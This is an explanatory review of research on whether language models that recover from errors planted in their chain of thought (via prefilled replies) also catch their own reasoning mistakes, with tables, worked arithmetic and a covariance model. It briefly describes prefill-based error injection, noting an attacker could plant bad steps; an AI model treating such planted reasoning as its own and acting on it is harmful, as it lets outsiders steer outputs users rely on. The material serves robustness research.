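# Is resisting injected faulty reasoning the same skill as catching one's own honest errors?

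## The question, and the two tests behind it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can work through a problem in writing before they answer it. Sometimes the working contains a mistake, which the model may notice and fix a few lines later. Researchers study this in two ways. They can wait for a model to make a mistake on its own and see whether it corrects it, or they can insert a mistake into its working and let it continue from there.

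Planting a mistake in a model's reasoning is much more convenient than finding one the model made itself, because the researcher knows where the mistake is and what the correct line would have been, and can make thousands of cases. It also resembles a real threat, since an attacker who can edit a model's reasoning might plant a bad step. But a good score on planted mistakes is evidence of how well a model catches its own only if both tests measure the same ability, which has to be shown.

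### How a model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If q is the question and x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of the reply, the probability of a whole reply is a product of single steps:

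p(x₁, …, x_T | q) = p(x₁ | q) · p(x₂ | q, x₁) · … · p(x_T | q, x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Everything to the right of each bar is text already in the model's context. A standard model has no separate record of which tokens it generated and which ones someone else wrote.

After its initial training on a large body of text, a model only continues text. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) gives the example of asking such a model for the capital of France. It may respond with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Later training makes the model answer, but it still does so by continuing text.

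One consequence is that errors spread. *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example in which a small model answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The model treats the question as plain arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. A larger model then scores each token of the reply by how unlikely it is given the preceding text. This penalises the phrases that start the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which is predictable by that point.

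A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. Every later token can use the intermediate results already written, which is why a chain of thought helps and also why errors spread. A reasoning model is trained to write long chains of thought, which can include re-checks of earlier steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) includes a passage in which a model, halfway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, so the word "wait" marks a re-check, which may or may not find an error.

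### Two ways to train it

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies that the developer supplies and that a person or another model wrote. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each next token of the example. Formally, it increases the sum of log p(y_t | q, y₁, …, y_{t−1}), where the tokens y are those of the example reply.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes several replies, a program checks each final answer, and the update makes the tokens of the successful replies more likely. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of summing all primes below 20, where a reply scores 1 if the number in its answer box is 77 and 0 otherwise. Training pushes up the model's expected score. In the first stage of its work, DeepSeek-AI rewarded correct answers and a simple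 format, with reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another, and put no constraint on the content of the reasoning.

Thinking Machines compares the two methods to learning chess. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but happen in positions a beginner seldom reaches. Reinforcement learning is like playing many games without a coach. You see the positions your own play leads to, but you learn only whether you won, not which move lost the game.

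If the examples are all clean solutions, imitation never shows the model a mistake being corrected, or the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself. A developer can add corrections to the examples, but then somebody has to choose the mistakes. If training instead rewards the final answer, an attempt that makes a mistake and then corrects it scores 1, the same as an attempt with no mistakes, so recovery can earn reward without anyone having demonstrated it. But training can only strengthen recovery if the model already recovers on its own at least occasionally.

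### One multiplication, two tests

To plant a mistake, a researcher can prefill a model's reply, which means writing the first part and having the model continue from there. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Create a Message*, gives a harmless example in which the developer begins the reply to a multiple-choice question with "The best answer is (" so that the model goes straight to a letter. According to the same page, some models reject such requests, and *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) notes that most closed models lack the feature. Experiments of this kind therefore rely mostly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and usually on small ones. Their results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

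To compute 1234 × 5678, the model multiplies 1234 by each digit of 5678, shifts the results into place, and adds them. The first addition is 9872 + 86380. In the thousands column, 9 + 6 plus a carried 1 makes 16, so the model should write 6 and carry 1, which turns the leading 8 into a 9. Suppose this last carry is missing.

| Line | Correct working | Working with the dropped carry |
|---|---|---|
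| 1234 × 8 | 9872 | 9872 |
| 1234 × 7 | 8638 | 8638 |
| 1234 × 6 | 7404 | 7404 |
| 1234 × 5 | 6170 | 6170 |
| 9872 + 86380 | 96252 | 86252 |
| add 740400 | 836652 | 826652 |
| add 6170000 | 7006652 | 6996652 |

After the slip, every later line is correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

In one run, the model drops the carry itself. This is an own error (also called "natural" or "on-policy"), a wrong step that the model generates while trying to answer correctly. In the other run, the model or the researcher writes the first four lines correctly, then the researcher types "9872 + 86380 = 86252" and lets the model continue. This is an inserted error (also called "injected", "synthetic" or "off-policy"). The recovery rate in either run is the share of continuations that still reach 7006652.

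Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, use the same product as their example, but their planted line adds a carry where none belongs and gives 106252. For both kinds of error, they cut the working right after its first wrong line and have a model continue from there. The on-policy errors come from a second model that shares the tested model's starting point but was trained only on clean solutions, so they are not strictly the tested model's own.

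As the formula above shows, the model computes its next-token probabilities from the text. If the two runs match token for token, from the question down to 86252, those probabilities are the same in both. Any difference between the tests therefore has to come from the cases that each test collects, or from text that doesn't quite match.

One difference between the tests is the errors themselves. A model makes its own errors in proportion to the probability it assigns them, so a model that never drops this carry never contributes this case, and the own-error test covers only problems where the model is weak. Researchers choose how to generate inserted errors. For an addition step, Wu and colleagues insert a carry error half the time, and otherwise make changes such as adding a small random integer or replacing one or two digits. Inserted errors can resemble the model's own closely or only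 slightly. Adversarial corruptions, which somebody selects or optimises to make the model fail, aren't meant to resemble them.

Another difference is who appears to have written the error. Chat systems mark each stretch of text as the user's or the model's. Tsui's test places the same error, which can be as simple as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3, once in the user's message and once in the model's reply. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues report in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that even text inserted into the model's reply can differ in style from what the model would write, and that this can reveal the insertion.

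The two kinds of error also differ in what they show about the model's knowledge. A model may drop a carry by chance. If it gives 95% probability to the right digit and 5% to the wrong one, it will sometimes write the wrong one, and a second attempt will probably come out right. Or the model may get this sum wrong systematically, in which case redoing it produces 86252 again. A model's own error is some evidence for the systematic case. An error that a researcher typed is no evidence of what the model can do, and a model that adds well can work out the right sum and compare the two. Tsui gives this as a reason to prefer inserted errors, because when a model leaves its own error uncorrected, one can't tell whether it lacked the knowledge or had it and didn't use it.

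### Detection, location, repair

Fixing a mistake involves up to three stages, and a model can manage some without the others. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, defines each as a separate task. Detection means judging whether a given solution to a problem is right or wrong. Location means identifying the first wrong step in a wrong solution. Repair (Li says "correction") means producing a new solution that ends in the right answer, with or without being told where the old one failed. When a model does this without outside feedback on whether it was wrong, researchers call it intrinsic self-correction.

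The multiplication shows how a model can complete one stage without completing the others. In a check called casting out nines, you add up the digits of each number and keep the remainder after division by 9. The remainder is 1 for 1234 and 8 for 5678, so the product must leave 1 × 8 = 8. The faulty answer, 6996652, leaves 7. This shows that the answer is wrong but not where the error is. A model could then find the bad addition and still write 86252 when it redid the sum. It could also discard the working and start again without locating the error.

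A model can even repair a mistake without visibly detecting it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023), which separates mistake finding from output correction, includes a chain of thought that sorts four words alphabetically. The fourth step leaves out the word "hypochlorite", which counts as a mistake, but the fifth lists all four words in the right order without mentioning the omission.

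A study that counts final answers would record that as a recovery, but one that looks for an admission would miss it. Wu and colleagues count an error as recognised only if the next step consists of the words "Ah! I made a mistake", and as corrected only if the step after that is right. Li's detection task gives the model a finished solution and asks whether it contains an error. This is easier in one respect, because the question tells the model there may be an error. At all three stages, a model can also raise a false alarm by doubting or changing a step that was correct.

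### What "the same skill" could mean

People who say that resisting planted errors and catching one's own are the same skill could mean at least three things.

The claim that the two are the same skill could mean that they are correlated, so models that do well on one test also do well on the other. To check this, one runs both tests on many models and compares the rankings. The claim could also mean that the two share machinery, so a single model uses the same computations for both. Checking this requires examining the network's internal activity, and preferably intervening on it to see whether damaging or strengthening one ability does the same to the other. Or it could mean that the skill transfers, so training a model on one kind of error makes it better at the other kind. To check this, one trains a model on one kind and tests it on both.

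None of these guarantees the others. Correlation can arise from general ability alone, because a model that is better at arithmetic will do better on nearly any test with numbers in it, whatever parts of the network are involved.

The two skills could rely on the same mechanism and still not correlate across models. Suppose each model has a single internal checker that treats all working the same way, whoever wrote it. In the own-error test, that checker would mostly be applied to the kinds of errors its model tends to make. Some models' checkers might miss those errors while others catch them, so two models could score the same on planted errors and very differently on their own. Training on planted errors could also fail to transfer to a model's own errors, if it taught the model to react to some quirk of the planted lines and left the checker unchanged.

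Transfer can occur without a common checker. Training on planted errors gives a model a lot of practice at arithmetic, and better arithmetic could help with both tests in separate ways. A gain within one model after training is also weak evidence of how a dozen models with different histories will rank.

Wu and colleagues hypothesize that a model may learn two separate circuits (parts of the network that each carry out a particular computation), one to work out a step and one to verify it, with no good connection from the verifier back to the solver. If they are right, resisting injected faulty reasoning and catching one's own errors could share the machinery for detecting errors but not for repairing them.

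That leaves three candidate answers.

The simplest answer is that they are the same skill. The model checks the working so far against what it can compute and fixes what fails, regardless of where each line came from. Scores on the two tests may still differ, because some errors are harder to catch than others. On this view, the gap would close if researchers matched the errors for difficulty and presented them in the same way.

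Alternatively, resisting planted errors and catching one's own could be two separate skills. Resisting a planted error might depend on noticing a line that the model would be unlikely to write, whereas catching its own error means rejecting a line that it found likely. If so, training or an intervention should be able to change one ability without changing the other, even when the planted errors are well matched to the model's own.

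The remaining candidate is that a model has one capacity to check and repair errors, but what triggers it depends on circumstances such as who seems to be speaking, and the errors it has to catch differ between the tests. Tsui's terms fit this view. He separates knowledge (whether the model can identify and fix the error), attribution (whether correction starts, given whose text it appears to be) and triggering (whether a word like "Wait" starts a re-check by itself). If this view is right, the two abilities should look different in ordinary use and more alike when an experimenter supplies the trigger and matches the errors, except where the model lacks the knowledge to do better.

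## How often models catch their own errors, and why those errors are hard to catch

### The results from 2023

Early results on whether models can correct their own errors were discouraging. Several groups had reported that models improve their answers when asked to look again, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that prominent examples of that improvement relied on the answer key. Those experiments checked each answer against the key and ended the review as soon as the answer was right, so a model could correct a wrong answer but never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one.

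Huang and colleagues ran the experiments again without the answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote down any problems, then answered again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, a loss of 13 right answers in a sample of 200 questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, whereas with the answer key it had risen to 84.3%. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer, it replaced a right one with a wrong one more often than it corrected a wrong one. Its accuracy fell much further on multiple-choice questions about common sense, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of review.

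Some of this depends on how the request is worded. GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on GSM8K when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain. Llama-2, given the same prompt, still dropped from 62.0% to 41.5% over two rounds. Models after 2023 also have this problem. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science problems, five models that don't write long chains of thought made 342 answers worse and 233 better when they reviewed their own work.

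Huang and colleagues blamed the models' inability to judge whether their reasoning was right. Tyen and colleagues tested what happens when the model doesn't have to judge. They had Google's PaLM 2 solve problems from five tasks, such as sorting words and keeping track of objects that people swap. Human annotators (or a program, for one task) marked the first wrong step in each solution. PaLM 2 then replaced that step with a different one and continued from there.

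Restarting from the faulty step fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step fixed between 5% and 22%, so knowing where the error was helped a lot, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. When PaLM 2 redid the faulty step, it often wrote the same thing again, so the procedure had to allow up to eight attempts to get a different step.

The models also had trouble finding the error. PaLM 2 could name the first wrong step in its own solutions, or correctly report that there was none, at most 25% of the time. GPT-4 was right 53% of the time on the same solutions.

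### Finding mistakes in other systems' work

Tyen and colleagues released these solutions as a test called BIG-Bench Mistake, and newer models do far better on it. The percentages below, for naming the first wrong step, come from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*

| Task | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | o3 |
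|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck languages | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 64.3 |

Dyck languages are strings of nested brackets that the solver must close in the right order. The jump from 17.1% for GPT-4 to 88.7% for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, is a little misleading. GPT-4 scored 17.1% when asked for one direct answer about a whole solution. When Tyen and colleagues asked it about each step separately, on a smaller sample, it scored 44.3%. However, GPT-4 had worked examples in its prompt and o3 had none.

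The two Qwen models make a cleaner comparison because they are the same size and come from the same developer. The one that reasons at length does far better at word sorting and Dyck languages, but the two do equally well at arithmetic and tracking objects.

PaLM 2 wrote all of these solutions, so o3 and Qwen are checking the mistakes of a different, older system. A high score shows that a model can find the kinds of errors PaLM 2 made, but it doesn't show how well the model finds its own.

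Mistakes by stronger models are harder to find. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to olympiad-level problems, and had mathematicians grade every step. On these solutions, o3 scored 60.3% at identifying the first wrong step, and GPT-5, the best of the 29 checkers they tested, scored 70.6%. These scores average the accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Weak checkers marked nearly every step as correct.

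Pandit and colleagues also had the three solvers check their own solutions. Each solver's judgments matched the mathematicians' on a larger share of steps than it had got right. A solver that approved every step would match them only on the steps it had got right, so these solvers were catching some of their own errors.

All three models caught errors at the highest rate in solutions by Claude, the weakest solver. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught errors at the lowest rate in Gemini's solutions. Gemini may have a blind spot for its own work, or its errors may simply be hard for any model to catch.

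*Variation in Verification* (2025) reports the same tendency from a larger experiment, in which 15 models checked solutions by 15 models. Weak solvers often contradict themselves, which reveals the error. If a strong solver overlooks a case early on, the rest of its solution may still follow consistently, so a checker is more likely to accept it.

### Detection and repair, measured separately

Li tested three older models, DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, on their own errors. Each model attempted the same 500 harder GSM8K problems, and Li kept the 346 solutions with a wrong final answer. Each model then judged whether its own wrong solutions were correct. In separate prompts, it tried to correct them, once without help and once with a hint about where the error was.

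| Model | Wrong solutions | Judged wrong | Repaired without hint | Repaired with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) | 8 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) | 26 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) | 19 (13%) |

Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, yet repaired 29% of them. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its own and repaired 27%. Li concludes that detection and repair are largely independent.

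The repair figures are easy enough to understand, since repair doesn't require detection. The detection figures are harder to interpret because Li gives them only for wrong solutions, and a model that answered "incorrect" every time would score 100%. Without a false alarm rate, we can't tell whether GPT-3.5 is a good judge of its work or just tends to call any solution incorrect.

Li's hints made two of the three models worse, which appears to conflict with the result from Tyen and colleagues. (Li's abstract says the hints hurt all three, but DeepSeek went from 5 repairs to 8.) The difference is that Tyen and colleagues supplied the error's true location, while Li had each model guess it, and a wrong guess directs the model to a step that was fine.

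Li also let the models verify and re-solve for up to three rounds, which brought GPT-3.5 to 68% and Claude to 61%, but DeepSeek only to 20%. The main problem for Huang and colleagues' models was changing right answers to wrong ones, but Li's models had no right answers to change because every solution in this experiment started out wrong.

Li emphasises that DeepSeek, which solved 94% of the problems, repaired a smaller share of its errors than GPT-3.5, which solved 66%. Li attributes this to "error depth". An arithmetic slip is shallow, and a second look will often fix it. Misreading the problem is a deep error because the second look is likely to start from the same misreading. If a strong model makes few slips, most of its remaining errors will be deep. The models' own classification fits this account, with calculation errors making up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's.

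The data are too thin to establish any of this. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and repairing three more would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The 95% confidence intervals for the two repair rates are 6–35% and 20–34%, so the second lies entirely within the first. The classification of errors may also be unreliable, because a model that has misread a problem is poorly placed to report that it did. DeepSeek's percentages for the three types of error (44, 33 and 22) also don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30. They would fit 4, 3 and 2 out of 9, so the classification may cover only some of the errors.

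Error depth is still a plausible explanation. *Variation in Verification* and *Hard2Verify* used far more data, and both found that errors by stronger solvers are harder to catch. But other models did much of the checking in those experiments, so the results don't establish that stronger models repair fewer of their own errors.

### Agents that recover while they work

Agents are models that carry out tasks on a computer, for example by clicking and typing in a browser. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of such agents and found 1,403 errors. Two language models proposed the error labels, and three researchers checked every one.

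In one run, an agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's website. It noticed the problem on the next step, and three steps later it reopened the airline's page to continue the search. Duan and colleagues count this as a recovery because the agent resolved the error without outside help, even though the task as a whole may still fail.

On OSWorld, a set of desktop and browser tasks, the agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%). On a separate set of web tasks, they recovered from 66 of 201 (32.8%). The lower rate doesn't show that recovery is harder on web tasks, because a different model, GPT-5, performed them with different software. The labellers also had less evidence for the web tasks, since those recordings contain no screenshots.

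Recovery was usually quick, with a median of two steps on OSWorld and three on the web tasks, though one recovery took 78 steps. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, there was no identifiable point at which the agent recognised the error. The agent carried on with the task and the problem went away.

These results don't fit a general rule that stronger models repair less. On OSWorld tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. The results don't refute Li either, because the agents got feedback that a model doing algebra lacks, such as a screenshot of the wrong page after a wrong click. This isn't intrinsic self-correction in the strict sense, and 54.8% doesn't estimate how often a model catches errors in a chain of thought.

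### One checker, two catch rates

Each of these percentages was measured on a particular collection of errors, and the same model can score very differently on another. A short calculation shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose that a model has a single checker that ignores who wrote a line. For each step of the model's work, let e be the probability that the model gets the step wrong, and c the probability that the checker catches an error there. Write E[·] for the average over all steps. Then the model makes E[e] errors per step and catches E[ec] errors per step, and the share of its own errors that it catches is

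E[ec] / E[e]

The covariance of e and c is defined as Cov(e, c) = E[ec] − E[e]·E[c]. It is negative if the steps that the model tends to get wrong are also the steps where it checks badly. Solving for E[ec] and dividing by E[e] gives

catch rate on own errors = E[c] + Cov(e, c) / E[e]

A researcher who is equally likely to insert an error at any step measures E[c]. On these assumptions, the two tests differ only by the last term.

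Suppose a model takes 1,000 steps. On the 900 it is familiar with, it makes an error 1% of the time and catches 90% of its errors. On the 100 it misunderstands, it makes an error 40% of the time and catches only 10% of them.

| | Familiar steps | Misunderstood steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Own errors | 9 | 40 | 49 |
| Own errors caught | 8.1 | 4 | 12.1 (25%) |
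| Errors inserted, one per step | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Inserted errors caught | 810 | 10 | 820 (82%) |

With the same checker, the model catches about 25% of its own errors and 82% of the inserted ones. Misunderstood steps make up a tenth of the work but produce four fifths of the model's own errors. In the formula, the covariance is about −0.028 and E[e] is 0.049. Their ratio is about −0.57, so the catch rate on the model's own errors is 0.82 − 0.57 = 0.25.

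A gap of this size is therefore no evidence that resisting inserted errors and catching one's own are separate skills. It doesn't show that they are one skill either, since two separate mechanisms could produce the same pair of numbers. A more informative test would insert errors where the model tends to make them, with 40 on misunderstood steps for every 9 on familiar ones. If a single checker handles both inserted errors and the model's own, it should then catch about 25% of the inserted ones too.

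Real insertion experiments can favour familiar steps even more than the example does. Von Recum and colleagues, for instance, inserted errors only into problems that all their models had solved.

The example leaves out that how easy an error is to catch depends on the wrong line as well as on the step. A checker that would notice a sum with two extra digits may miss a dropped carry. To account for this, we can give every possible wrong line its own probabilities of occurring and of being caught. The rate at which a model catches its own errors is then still an average weighted towards the lines it is likely to write. Inserted errors differ from the model's own errors both in where they occur and in what the wrong line is, because the researcher chooses both.

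The algebra does not require the covariance to be negative. A model might often get long sums wrong but be good at checking them. Its errors would then fall where its checking is strongest, and it would catch a larger share of its own errors than of inserted ones. Experiments are needed to show whether models actually err where they check badly.

### Evidence that models err where they check badly

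The most direct test so far is *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six in a fresh context, without being told which model had given which answer. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was overall and how convincing each wrong answer was to the models in general.

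All six models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than comparable wrong answers from other models, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher. For example, a model that accepts 60% of the other models' wrong answers would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

Jin and colleagues also had the models solve the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the old error or was compatible with it, so solving the problem again couldn't expose the error.

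A check can do better if it uses a different method from the one that produced the answer, as casting out nines does for multiplication. When a model accepted an answer but gave a different one on a second attempt, Jin and colleagues had it identify a small visual detail that would distinguish the two. The model then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. Overall, this caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

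A model may be lenient with its own errors because it still has the misunderstanding that led to them, as in the example with 1,000 steps, or because it favours text that resembles its own. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that models also accept more wrong answers from other models whose solutions resemble theirs. A shared misunderstanding could explain this, but so could a preference for similar wording, because the measure of resemblance compares whole texts and could pick up wording too.

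Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, come closer to isolating the cases that models misunderstand. They took a model's most likely answer to each trivia or science question, asked the question 15 more times, and picked out the errors where all the answers agreed. These consistent errors were about as common in large models as in small ones, or slightly more common, while errors that varied between attempts became much rarer as models grew.

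The consistent errors were also harder to detect. When Llama 3.1 8B judged its own answers to science questions, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time if the error varied between attempts and 63% if it was consistent, where guessing would give 50%. Another model can help, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. These were short factual answers without long chains of reasoning, but the consistent errors look much like the misunderstood steps in the example.

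If larger models make fewer slips but just as many misunderstandings, Li's paradox could arise without any change in the checker. Suppose that further training halves the model's errors on familiar steps and changes nothing else. The model now makes 44.5 errors and catches 8.05 of them. Its catch rate falls from 25% to 18%, so it looks worse at correcting itself even though it has become a better solver.

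The same reasoning may also explain a result from Duan and colleagues. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, but only 47.5% of errors of other types. They suggest that the agent learns from the first recovery. It may, but an error type the agent has already recovered from is also more likely to be one it handles well.

### Errors that never reach the data

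Many studies of self-correction, including Li's, start by collecting wrong final answers. If a model drops a carry but fixes it two lines later, its final answer is right, so these studies leave the solution out. They include only errors the model didn't fix while solving the problem, which are mostly the ones it is bad at catching.

Suppose that each of the model's own 49 errors in the example would lead to a wrong final answer unless the model fixed it while writing. The model fixes 12.1 of them, and 36.9 survive, of which 36 are on misunderstood steps. A researcher then asks the model to look again at the surviving errors. If its chances of catching each error are the same as before, it catches 0.8 on familiar steps and 3.6 on misunderstood ones, or 12% of the surviving errors.

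Suppose a second model has the same checker but uses it only when asked. All 49 of its errors reach the researcher, and when asked, it catches 25% of them. The first model, which checks its work as it goes, therefore appears to be half as good at self-correction as the second.

Reasoning models appear to check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek-R1 family, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In the same study, the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from filtering their own finished answers, perhaps because they had already caught the errors they could detect.

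*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) measured how close a small reasoning model was to the right answer at different points in its chains of thought, using problems from a mathematics competition. About every 1,000 tokens, the researchers cut the chain, made the model answer immediately 100 times, and recorded the share of right answers. In chains that ended in a right answer, this share generally rose but sometimes fell before recovering. Looking only at final answers would hide these falls. Not every fall is necessarily an error, since the model may just have tried an unpromising approach, but some could easily be errors that it later fixed. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, the share stayed low throughout, as one would expect if the model never understood the problem.

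A study can also select in the other direction. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) looks for self-corrections only in responses that reached the right answer, and sorts them by whether clear evidence of an error or only a suspicion prompted them. This is a reasonable way to study what prompts a correction, but it would give a poor estimate of how often models catch their errors, because it leaves out most of the cases where the model failed to correct itself.

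Duan and colleagues avoid both kinds of selection by labelling errors throughout each run, whether or not the run succeeded. Doing the same for mathematical reasoning takes a lot of work. The graders for *Hard2Verify* spent more than 500 hours on 200 solutions. Those were finished proofs, so the models may already have removed the mistakes they noticed.

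## What happens when a mistake is inserted into a model's reasoning

Labelling a model's own errors takes so much expert work that most experiments on recovery insert the error instead. They usually go like this:

1. A model solves a problem with a chain of thought. Many studies keep only the solutions that reach the right answer.
2. The researcher cuts the chain at a chosen point and discards the rest.
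3. The researcher adds a faulty step at the cut, or puts one in place of the last step. Another language model often writes it.
4. The tested model continues from there to a final answer, often several times.
5. A program or another model compares each final answer with the right one.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to test whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes, not to study correction. They measured how often the answer changed after they added a mistake. In one of their problems, 30% of a population own a TV, and 24% of the owners have at least four. The model originally multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. When a faulty step changed the 24% to 20%, the model got 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

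Inserting a mistake into the model's reasoning changed its answer about half the time on algebra word problems, averaged over insertion points, but only 7% of the time on easy science questions. The model got 96% of those science questions right without writing any reasoning, so it could usually answer correctly even if it ignored the faulty reasoning. Lanham and colleagues treat an unchanged answer as a warning that the written reasoning may not have produced it. Later studies count the same outcome as a recovery. An unchanged answer shows only that the error didn't affect the final result, so it isn't enough to determine which interpretation is right.

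### Nine reasoning models, seven changes

Von Recum and colleagues ran the procedure on nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They started with 600 olympiad problems that all nine had solved. They cut each model's own solution at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length and tested seven changes at each cut. The same model then continued from each altered solution eight times, for a total of 168,000 continuations per model. A model passed a case if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

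Three of the changes could mislead the model: a wrong next step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a chain of thought about an unrelated subject. Two were noise: random characters scattered through the last step, and a Wikipedia paragraph in place of that step. The remaining two, a correct next step and a paraphrase of the whole chain so far, should have been harmless. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has no training in long reasoning, wrote both.

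The table shows the percentage of problems that five of the models passed when the change came 10% of the way through.

| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | False fact | Unrelated opening | Wikipedia text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 82.5 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 93.3 | 77.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 91.8 | 98.0 | 81.3 |
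| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 48.7 | 93.2 | 99.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 96.6 | 84.7 | 99.1 |

Wrong steps did little damage. All but the smallest of the nine models stayed above 91% after a wrong step at every cut point. The worst failures came from changes of subject, such as EXAONE's 48.7% after an unrelated opening. These errors were not selected for the harm they do, as adversarial corruptions would be.

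In the first two columns, the 1.5B model failed on 18.4% of the problems after an inserted wrong step and on 14.9% after an inserted correct one. The error therefore can't have caused most of the failures in the first column. The model had already solved each problem once, but a small model may fail an olympiad problem on a second attempt. The cleanest control would be to cut the chain at the same point and insert nothing.

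Some of the "wrong" steps may also have been right. In the problem von Recum and colleagues use as an illustration, writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number N gives a number that is 12 less than nine times N. Their example of a wrong step is that the new number is 500 plus the original, "which is 12 less than 9 times the original number". But 500 + N = 9N − 12 is the correct equation, and it gives N = 64. One example doesn't show how often this happened. The invented facts did no more harm than the wrong steps, though, so mislabelled steps are unlikely to be the main reason for the high scores.

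Early changes generally did more harm than late ones. After a wrong step, the 1.5B model passed 81.6% of the problems when the cut came 10% of the way through and 93.3% when it came at 90%. After a correct step, its score rose by almost the same amount, from 85.1% to 96.2%. An early cut leaves more of the solution to rewrite, which gives the model more chances to go wrong on its own. Position can have the opposite effect when the error is the model's own. In the failed Qwen3-4B solutions that *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) examines, continuations often succeed from early cuts but rarely from late ones, presumably because a late cut keeps the mistake.

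Small models did worse after several inserted mistakes than after one. On logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The 1.5B model fell from 63.4% after one wrong step to 45.6% after five, and a 7B model fell from 94.2% to 84.9%. QwQ-32B fell only from 99.8% to 99.1%.

In another experiment, one model wrote the first 30% of the solution and a different one took over after the change. The 1.5B model passed 65.3% of the time when it continued its own chain and 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's. QwQ-32B passed 99.3% of the time when it continued its own chain and 97.1% when it continued the 1.5B model's. The pass rate depended mainly on which model finished the solution, and little on whether that model had also written the beginning. This is some evidence against a special blindness to one's own text,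 but the beginnings came from solutions that had ended in the right answer, so the experiment doesn't test blindness to one's own errors.

### Doubt, and what sets it off

To see how the models recovered, von Recum and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each of the 20 sentences after a change pointed out an error or irrelevant material in the reasoning so far. In undisturbed chains, 15.3% of sentences did this. The share jumped after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. Noise and misleading text caused the largest jumps, and a correct step caused a smaller one.

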